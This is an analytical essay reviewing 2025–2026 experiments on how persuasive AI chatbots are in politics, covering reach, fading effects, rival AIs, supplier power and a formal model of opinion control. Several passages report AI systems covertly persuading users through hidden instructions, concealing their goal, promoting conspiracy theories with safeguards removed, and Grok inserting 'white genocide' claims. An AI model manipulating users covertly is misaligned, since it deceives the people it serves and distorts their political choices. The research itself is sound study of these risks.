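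Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. They randomly assigned people to chat with one of four models or watch a video of 30 to 60 seconds, both arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The video raised the share in favor by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. Chatbots arguing against a higher minimum wage had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a video. The 5.9 is an adjusted figure from an earlier study, because a technical fault stopped the new video from playing. Instructing the chatbots to use facts did not make them more persuasive overall here, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

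The chatbots' advantage over video is less impressive given how much longer they took. A typical chatbot wrote about 600 words over seven turns, which must have taken people several minutes to read and answer, while a video of a minute or less had two thirds of the effect. The video's effect of 13.5 points is also far larger than advertising seems to have in real elections, partly because few people have firm opinions about tuition for immigrants. People in surveys also pay attention and answer immediately, and it is not clear that this inflates the effects of videos and chatbots equally.

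### AI against skilled human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched people at random with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which, for a text conversation about one of ten British policies. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed people's views compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

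| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could see its instructions and what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterward, but their results improved by an amount small enough to be due to chance.

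When researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the AI had to write about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

AI's advantage in these conversations seems to come mostly from how much it can say, and less from special skill at choosing what to say. The platform may have exaggerated that advantage somewhat, because it disabled pasting and didn't let human persuaders type while they waited for an answer. A campaign worker with a file of prepared replies could presumably have made more claims than the debaters did. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out AI's ability to hold thousands of conversations at the same time.

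AI also persuaded people to donate more money, though the amounts were small. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while one with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for years.

### How many people it reaches

All these people had agreed to take a paid survey. David Rand, a senior researcher on the *Nature* study, told Waldron that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, and that getting people to engage is hard.

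Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other common features, gave registered voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. It could do this at most once per relevant session. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

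Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much opinions vary between people), compared with 0.36 for a single conversation of open persuasion. Support for a specific proposal for $1,500 a month rose by 21 percentage points with the open conversation and by 1 point with the covert persuasion, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

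Lack of reach is part of the explanation. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was meant to persuade. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, but 40 percent of the group still never encountered the subject.

But most of the gap would have remained even if everybody had received the intended arguments. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one of them by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who received one was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is double the overall result but only a fifth of what the open conversation achieved. The rest of the gap probably arose because a passing mention is a weak message. Sentences naming basic income came to 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in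 the open one.

Reaching more people therefore seems to mean persuading each of them less. An assistant can slip a remark into a conversation about household budgets, but the remark has little effect on opinion. The long, fact-filled argument that works in experiments requires someone willing to have it. A company could make its assistant try harder to persuade, though some users noticed even the mild attempts.

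People were probably easier to reach in the experiment than they usually are, because participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week and the topic was close to work and money. On this platform, immigration came up in 0.3 percent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 percent. Velez and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, for American conversations in the last week of September 2026. About 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. At the 0.51 percent rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections about once every twenty weeks. A few people probably discuss them often, and many never do. Those who discuss them often are likely to be the most interested in politics, and so the hardest to persuade.

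Campaigns can raise the subject with voters themselves. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of persuading large numbers of voters with chatbots and with ordinary campaigning. They counted both of Zaller's steps, receiving a message and accepting it. They concluded that ordinary methods were much easier to scale, but that the risk from chatbots would probably increase as more people used them.

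The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that studying how far a message moves each person neglects how many people see it. A less persuasive message can have a larger total effect if it reaches more people. If 10 percent of a public had a conversation that moved them 10 points, and 30 percent read an AI-written message that moved them 7, the conversations would move average opinion by 1 point and the messages by 2.1. But the 7-point figure comes from people who had a reason to read the message, and most political mail gets less attention.

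### How much of the effect lasts

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people who had talked with AI, debaters and canvassers, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable when people received another £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

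Follow-ups after a few weeks find that much more of the effect remains. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the *Nature* study's *Peer Review File*, referees put the figure for the US election at about a third after a month. In a smaller test by Velez and colleagues, people discussed social media with an assistant that favored it, and 60 percent of the effect remained three weeks later.

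These figures don't fit a constant rate of forgetting. If people lost 60 percent of the remaining effect each month, an effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.1 after five months and to practically nothing after ten. The measured 1.9 points suggest that most of the effect fades within weeks while a small part lasts much longer. The receive-accept-sample model would predict this, just as the woman's support for the trade agreement fell back only part of the way. But the comparison is rough because the studies used different AI models and issues.

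Conversations may affect people for longer than campaign advertisements, whose effects mostly fade within weeks, but it is hard to be sure without a study that follows both for the same length of time. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that even a short article or video from partisan media can have an effect lasting up to a week.

### Multiplying effect, reach and retention

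If 10 percent of a public has one conversation like those in the 2026 experiments, average opinion immediately moves by 0.10 × 12.9, or about 1.3 points. Five to ten months later, 0.10 × 1.9, or about 0.2 points, remains. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of reach, assuming that 40 percent of the effect is left after one month.

| Share of the public reached | Shift at once | After one month | After five to ten months |
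|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

A side that reached 10 percent of voters in the last few days before a referendum would still have most of the 1.3 points when people voted. If it had held the same conversations the previous winter, it would have about 0.2 points left.

A shift in average agreement can also change a vote by more or fewer percentage points than the shift itself. The open conversation about basic income moved people by 0.49 on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100, but it changed support for the $1,500 proposal by 21 percentage points. Many people were evidently close to the line between support and opposition. With 10 percent reach, the vote on the proposal would change by about 2 points. However, those conversations always opposed the person's existing view, while a campaign would waste some of its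 conversations on people who already agreed with it.

The result is much smaller for presidential candidates. If a pro-Harris chatbot had talked to a tenth of likely Trump voters, the average rating among all likely Trump voters would have moved about 0.4 points toward Harris, and few would have changed their vote.

The calculation assumes that the people reached would respond like the people in the experiments. If only committed partisans were willing to discuss politics with a chatbot, they might move half as far, and reaching 10 percent of the public would shift average opinion by 0.65 points. A chatbot that people consult because they are undecided could instead have a larger effect on a smaller share of the public. In a close race, an average shift of about three quarters of a point could matter more if it came entirely from undecided people than if it came from people whose minds were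 made up.

### What repetition might add

People who use a chatbot every day could have many such conversations. If each one added 12.9 points and people kept 40 percent of the accumulated effect from month to month, a monthly conversation would take them to 18 points after the second and 20 after the third, leveling off at

12.9/(1 − 0.4) = 21.5 points

That probably overstates the effect, because it assumes the tenth conversation offers as many new reasons as the first. If later conversations only reminded people of what they had forgotten, a monthly conversation would restore the shift to 12.9 points each time but not raise it further. Even then, with 10 percent reach, the average shift would return to 1.3 points every month, whereas without the repeated conversations it would fade to 0.2.

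There is little evidence about which of these is closer to the truth. Velez and colleagues asked users about basic income every week and found no sign that the effect of covert persuasion was growing. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion received 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 for the bottom third, but their views did not shift further. However, about two brief mentions in eight weeks barely test the effect of repeated argument. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future work whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

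Testing whether effects build up with repeated exposure is also difficult. Baum and colleagues calculate that an experiment able to detect a build-up from several doses of partisan media would need an unrealistic number of people. The number required rises with the square of the precision needed, so detecting a difference one fifth as large takes about 25 times as many participants. AI conversations have larger effects than short articles, which should make a build-up easier to detect, but participants would also have to keep coming back for months.

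### When people hear both sides from AI

Most of these experiments give each person one persuader. Even the contest between AI and debaters compared average results for people who talked with an AI and people who talked with a debater, so nobody heard a debater answer the AI. In the *Peer Review File*, one referee warned that shifts of 2 or 3 points might not meaningfully influence a national election, where voters hear many competing messages.

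No published experiment seems to have exposed the same people to rival AI persuaders on a political issue and then measured their attitudes. The closest research tests whether people can supervise AI systems by listening to them debate, but these experiments ask people to judge facts.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical of them. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In others, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random. People changed their minds in 24 to 28 percent of the sessions with two copies and 35 to 38 percent of those with one, depending on their earlier views.

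Those figures understate the difference an opponent makes, because the lone adviser agreed with the person's first answer about half the time. When it disagreed, people changed their answer in about 60 percent of sessions (calculated from the study's results). With two debaters, one of whom always disagreed with the person, people changed their answer in about 26 percent of sessions. A second AI defending the person's first answer therefore seems to have prevented more than half of the changes.

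People's accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent after a debate, so the two debaters did not just cancel each other out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a rise from 41 to 58 percent with a newer model and ten little-known developments in science and technology. Neither study found a gain in accuracy with a lone adviser. The adviser may still have persuaded people. It argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so its successes would have largely canceled out in the average.

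Two equally capable persuaders thus had a net effect, in favor of the side that was right. This is somewhat like Gelman and King's view that balanced campaigns inform voters. Whether it carries over to politics probably depends on the issue. The effects of equally good AI persuaders might cancel out more completely on how much a country should tax inheritances, which no fact settles, than on a claim about masks that people can discover is false.

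In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with an AI. A version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed raised their belief in the theory by 13.6 points out of 100. In a second conversation, another copy rebutted the false claims and lowered their belief by 19.2 points, leaving them more doubtful than they had been at the start.

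The second AI had advantages that a political rival might lack. Participants learned that the first AI had misled them, and the correction came immediately, before the first AI could respond. The facts also usually supported the second AI's position. When the researchers told the models in another of the experiments to use only accurate arguments, the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory fell to 4.6 points, while the effect of arguing against one stayed at about 11. A rule requiring accuracy would therefore have strongly favored the side arguing against conspiracy theories.

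A direct political test would need four groups, with people talking to one persuader, the other, both or neither. Suppose an AI alone moves people 12.9 points in one direction and an elite debater alone moves them 8.3 points in the other. If the effects simply add, people who talk to both should move 4.6 points toward the AI's side. If the AI makes so many claims that people barely notice the debater's, the shift should be closer to 12.9. The shift could also be smaller than 4.6 if a few good objections make people doubt the rest of what the AI told them.

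## Whether an AI lead could keep rivals from offsetting it

Suppose one side in politics had much better persuasive AI than its opponents. The argument that it could escape the usual balance, in which rival messages offset each other, has five premises:

1. One actor's AI is much more persuasive than anything its rivals have.
2. The lead lasts long enough to affect a decision such as an election.
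3. Rivals can't answer, with AI or in any other way.
4. The AI reaches a large share of the public.
5. Opinion follows the imbalance between the two sides' messages.

All five conditions have to hold at once. Reach already looks doubtful, because few people discuss politics with chatbots. How opinion responds to an imbalance is unsettled. A tenfold cost advantage moved opinion by about 5 points in one of two simple models of competing campaigns and by 41 points in the other. The size of the lead and rivals' ability to answer are easier to test.

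### How large the lead would be and how long it would last

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so these models show roughly how far behind a determined rival would be. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them with closed models on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January.

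The real gap may be wider. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

With a gap of 93 days, the leader stays about three months ahead for as long as everyone improves at the same speed. But a chatbot probably doesn't become much more persuasive in three months, since even ten times as much computing power added only 1.6 points in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. General ability was also a poor guide to persuasiveness. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved people's opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), which were probably much larger models.

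The same experiments suggest that a rival could catch up with modest resources. Hackenburg and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, write at least twelve possible replies at each turn of a conversation. A second model then chose the reply it predicted would change the person's opinion most. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method increased the effect of large commercial models by only about 0.6 points on average.

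The model that chose the replies, however, was a version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues had trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict changes in people's opinions. A rival would need similar data, which may be harder to get than a good model. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't let its researchers share most transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because people could use transcripts labeled with their persuasive effects to train persuasive models. A company with hundreds of millions of users might be able to collect far more of this data than anyone else, which seems a likelier source of a lasting lead than general ability.

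Even a large lead in persuasiveness may not move the public far. Suppose the leader's chatbot moves people 14 points toward the leader's side, about what commercial models achieved in 2026, and the rival's moves them 9 points the other way. If both chatbots talk to the same tenth of the public and their effects add, average public opinion moves half a point toward the leader.

A rival with no AI would be worse off, mainly because people can't hold conversations as quickly as AI can. A million 14-minute conversations would take about 233,000 hours, or roughly 1,500 people working full time for a month. A national party could perhaps manage that, but a small campaign group could not. Either could do it with an ordinary chatbot, unless the company supplying it refused.

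### Companies that supply both sides

If both sides rent the same models, neither has a lead over the other, but the company that makes the models has power over both. In their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could tilt contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. For example, if both campaigns in a referendum use the same chatbot and the company doesn't allow it to argue for No, the Yes campaign has no AI opponent, however much money the No campaign has. Less obviously, the company could let the chatbot argue for both sides but supply more facts for one.

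An AI assistant can also favor one side by accident, giving opposing campaigns unequal help even when their instructions are the same. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the assistant brought up universal basic income in an average of 3.0 conversations per person when it was arguing in favor and 1.8 when it was arguing against. Its arguments against often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits, while its arguments in favor often mentioned no drawbacks. The covert effect was 0.057 standard deviations when it argued in favor and 0.022 when it argued against, although supporters of the policy had been easier to move than opponents in the open conversations.

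Models may also favor some countries without anyone intending it. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 American and Chinese models responded to requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others, in settings from office promotions to government. When a request would take power from someone else, the models tended to refuse less often if the target was from the United States or one of its allies than if the target was from China or one of its allies. The raw refusal rates differed by less than 2 percentage points. American and Chinese models showed the same tendency, so the companies were evidently not just favoring their own countries.

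The models differed much more in how often they refused anyone. Average refusal rates for these requests ranged from 1 to 35 percent, so a campaign that one company's model refused could usually get help from another's. *DeflectBench* (2026), which tests whether models will write deliberately fallacious arguments, found similar differences. When the requester claimed to be running a political campaign, two of the four models refused at least 85 percent of the time and the other two almost never did. Refusals depended little on which claim the argument was meant to support.

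These companies therefore seem to restrict persuasion by its purpose more than by the side it supports. But a neutral rule can have unequal effects. A ban on campaign chatbots harms a new party without volunteers more than a party with thousands of them. A rule that models must be accurate helps whichever side the facts support, as it did in the experiments on conspiracy theories.

An AI supplier's leverage over a campaign depends on the campaign having few alternatives. It would be strongest if one company's model were much better than the rest, or if all the leading companies adopted the same restrictions. A campaign would notice an outright refusal at once and could complain publicly, but it might never notice that a chatbot wrote slightly weaker arguments for its side unless someone gave the chatbot matching requests from both sides and compared the results.

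### Why a visible attempt invites a reply

A company could also try to persuade its own users instead of running campaigns. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which quickly made the news. Velez and colleagues built a far subtler assistant, but its users still rated it as more biased than a control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it noticeably less during the experiment, and real users might find it harder to leave an assistant they had relied on for years.

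An actor that argues openly with millions of people also shows its arguments to its opponents, who can join the conversations themselves. They can then rebut the arguments or attack the source. Attacking the source is much easier, and four experiments published in 2026 suggest that it works fairly well.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points without any disclosure and by 13.1 points with a label identifying the conversation as AI-generated. Nearly everyone knew they were talking to an AI even without the label. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its goal. Their opinions moved by 6.3 points, an estimated 6.83 points less than with the label alone. They also supported stronger penalties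 against the campaign behind the chatbot. European Union law has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI since August 2026, but in this experiment persuasion fell only when the chatbot's intent was also disclosed.

Warnings about party bias also reduce persuasion. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other party. The conversation changed their opinions 28 percent less than it did for people who had read nothing beforehand. Those who were warned also wrote more and argued back more, which fits Zaller's view that a cue about the source helps people resist a message.

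But a warning can work without mentioning a party. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a general warning that said only that someone can instruct a chatbot to persuade or manipulate people, and that the chatbot may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced opinion change by 48 percent. Adding which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference. The resistance axiom can't easily explain this, because the general warning didn't indicate whether the message would conflict with people's values.

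Such a warning would probably reduce the effect of both sides' chatbots, but this would still help the side with the weaker chatbot. If it halved effects of 14 and 9 points, the leader's advantage would shrink from 5 points to 2.5. A rival with poor AI, or none, therefore has good reason to make people suspicious of all AI persuasion.

These experiments probably overstate how much protection a rival could provide. Everyone in the treatment groups received the warning just before the conversation, whereas a real campaign would have to reach people first, and they would have to remember the warning. If a warning that halves the effect reaches only half the people who talk with a chatbot, the average effect falls by a quarter. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that people may get used to such disclosures, and that an actor can lie about its intentions.

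### How far a leader would want to move opinion

People who make the escape argument also tend to assume that an actor without effective rivals would move opinion as far as it could. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) presents a model in which it would not. In the model, a ruling elite prefers one of two policies, and its preference can change from one period to the next. It can adopt a policy only if at least half the public supports that policy. It can pay to change public support, but moving opinion by 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it by 10.

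Some invented numbers show what follows. Let moving opinion by *x* points cost *x*², and let getting the preferred policy in one period be worth 400. The group will then pay to move opinion by at most 20 points in the last period, because 20² is 400. Suppose 65 percent of the public supports policy A, and the group wants A too. It already has its majority, so more support gains it nothing now. But there is an even chance that it will want policy B next time and have to lower support for A to 50 percent. Ignoring any discount for the future, its options compare as follows:

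| Support for A that the group chooses now | Cost now | Expected cost or loss next period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25 | ½ × 400 = 200 | 225 |
| 65% (no change) | 0 | ½ × 225 = 112.5 | 112.5 |
| 60% | 25 | ½ × 100 = 50 | 75 |
| 50% | 225 | 0 | 225 |

The group does best to lower support for A slightly, even though it currently favors A. Raising support would cost money now and make a later change of policy more expensive. Kunievsky's single ruling group therefore either leaves opinion alone or moves it toward 50 percent, where a small push can produce a majority for either policy. It moves opinion there faster when persuasion is cheaper. Kunievsky describes an even split as maximal polarization, though the two halves need not dislike each other.

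Now suppose that a rival will rule in the next period and always wants the opposite policy from the first group. If support for A is 60 percent, a rival that wants B can spend 100 to lower it to 50 percent. If support is 70 percent, this would cost 400, as much as the policy is worth, so the rival leaves opinion alone. The first group can raise support from 65 to 70 percent for 25. It has an even chance of still wanting A next period, so the expected benefit is half of 400, or 200. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock". It protects only A, so if the first group comes to prefer B, the rival will want A and get it without having to change opinion.

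A rival can therefore cause opinion to move further than it would under a single ruler, but only while persuasion is fairly expensive. If both groups' costs fall to a quarter, the rival will pay to move opinion by up to 40 points, so support is safe only once it reaches 90 percent. If costs fall to a ninth, reversing even unanimous support costs only 278. In Kunievsky's simulations over many periods, when persuasion is cheap for both sides, opinion moves back toward an even split because neither side can deter the other.

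Kunievsky gives both groups the same costs, so the model doesn't directly describe a lead in AI. But if the first group's costs alone fell to a ninth in the example, that group could raise support for A from 30 to 70 percent for 178, and its rival, though free to reply, would still find 70 percent too expensive to reverse. The first group would gain 400 now and an expected 200 next period, which makes this better than stopping at 50 percent.

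That result depends on opinion staying where the leader put it. Most of the effect of a conversation with AI seems to fade within months, so the leader would have to keep paying to maintain its 70 percent. The model also assumes the rival stays silent until its turn to rule, whereas real opposition parties campaign all the time. A single ruler, too, has reasons to want more than a bare majority, if only because polls are imprecise and some decisions require more than half the votes. The model is more useful for showing that a leader's aims matter than for predicting how far opinion would move.

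### How large the effect could be

Those who expect AI to have a large influence can describe a fairly realistic case. A referendum concerns a subject few voters have thought about, the company with the best model serves only one side, and its chatbot talks with 30 percent of voters in the last week. A single open conversation about basic income changed support for one proposal by 21 percentage points. A similar effect among the voters reached might move the result by about 6 points, several times the largest effect Sides and colleagues found for a very large swing in television advertising.

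Those who think an AI lead could keep rivals from offsetting it can add that researchers have studied current models, mostly in single conversations. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. In 2023, Altman predicted that superhuman persuasion would arrive well before superhuman general intelligence. Truth may offer little protection, because people could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a determined company could do more than they did, since their assistant had deliberately restrained instructions and no special training in persuasion.

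Skeptics would first question whether an AI persuasion effort could reach 30 percent of voters. In August and September 2026, only about 0.7 percent of conversations on Velez and colleagues' platform concerned the midterm elections. People might also avoid a chatbot that kept arguing with them. When the researchers gave the same user messages to models told to persuade covertly and models told to persuade openly, software that predicts which replies users prefer scored the covert replies higher. An effort that large would also be hard to hide, and opponents could warn people about it. If warnings halved the effect, it would fall from 6 points to 3.

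The skeptics' best point is that the premises conflict. A company can hide its persuasion from rivals only if it keeps its arguments short and infrequent. If it starts early enough to reach most of the public, much of the effect on the first people it reaches will have faded by the vote.

This argument seems convincing for elections between well-known candidates. It is less convincing for an obscure ballot measure, where even 3 points could decide a close vote and opponents may not have the money to warn anyone. It would also weaken if people got most of their political information from one or two assistants, because a slight tilt would then reach nearly everyone without the assistant having to change the subject.

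### Persuading leaders instead of voters

An actor with better AI could try to avoid the problem of reaching the public directly by persuading the politicians, officials and journalists whom the public already listens to. They are few enough to approach individually. If leaders of every party came to support a policy, the public would hear almost only messages in favor of it, as it did with Nixon's price controls.

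Some evidence suggests that informed people are not much harder for AI to persuade. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with different groups of human persuaders.

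But these were survey participants, and no published experiment seems to have tested persuasive AI on politicians or senior officials. Politicians have staff who can check claims, and they hear from lobbyists on both sides. Their public positions also depend on more than what they believe. Kennedy, for example, already thought the war in Vietnam was hopeless, so a chatbot arguing this would have told him nothing new. An opposition party also gains from having something to oppose, whatever its leaders think privately.

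If AI converted half of a policy's opponents, the other half could still argue against it. If 50 prominent people oppose a policy, and AI has a 90 percent chance of converting each of them independently, the chance that it converts all 50 is about half a percent. Leaders influence one another, so complete agreement is more likely than that. But a single credible dissenter can matter a great deal, as Trudeau apparently did in 1992. Voters might also object if they learned how their leaders had reached agreement. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who received the strong warning about ChatGPT's bias became less supportive of politicians using AI to gather information about policy.

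Short-lived persuasion is usually more useful with leaders than with voters, because a legislator who changes her mind for a week can vote for a law that remains in force for decades. An actor needs only a majority of legislators to pass such a law, and it may not need to change public opinion before the next election.
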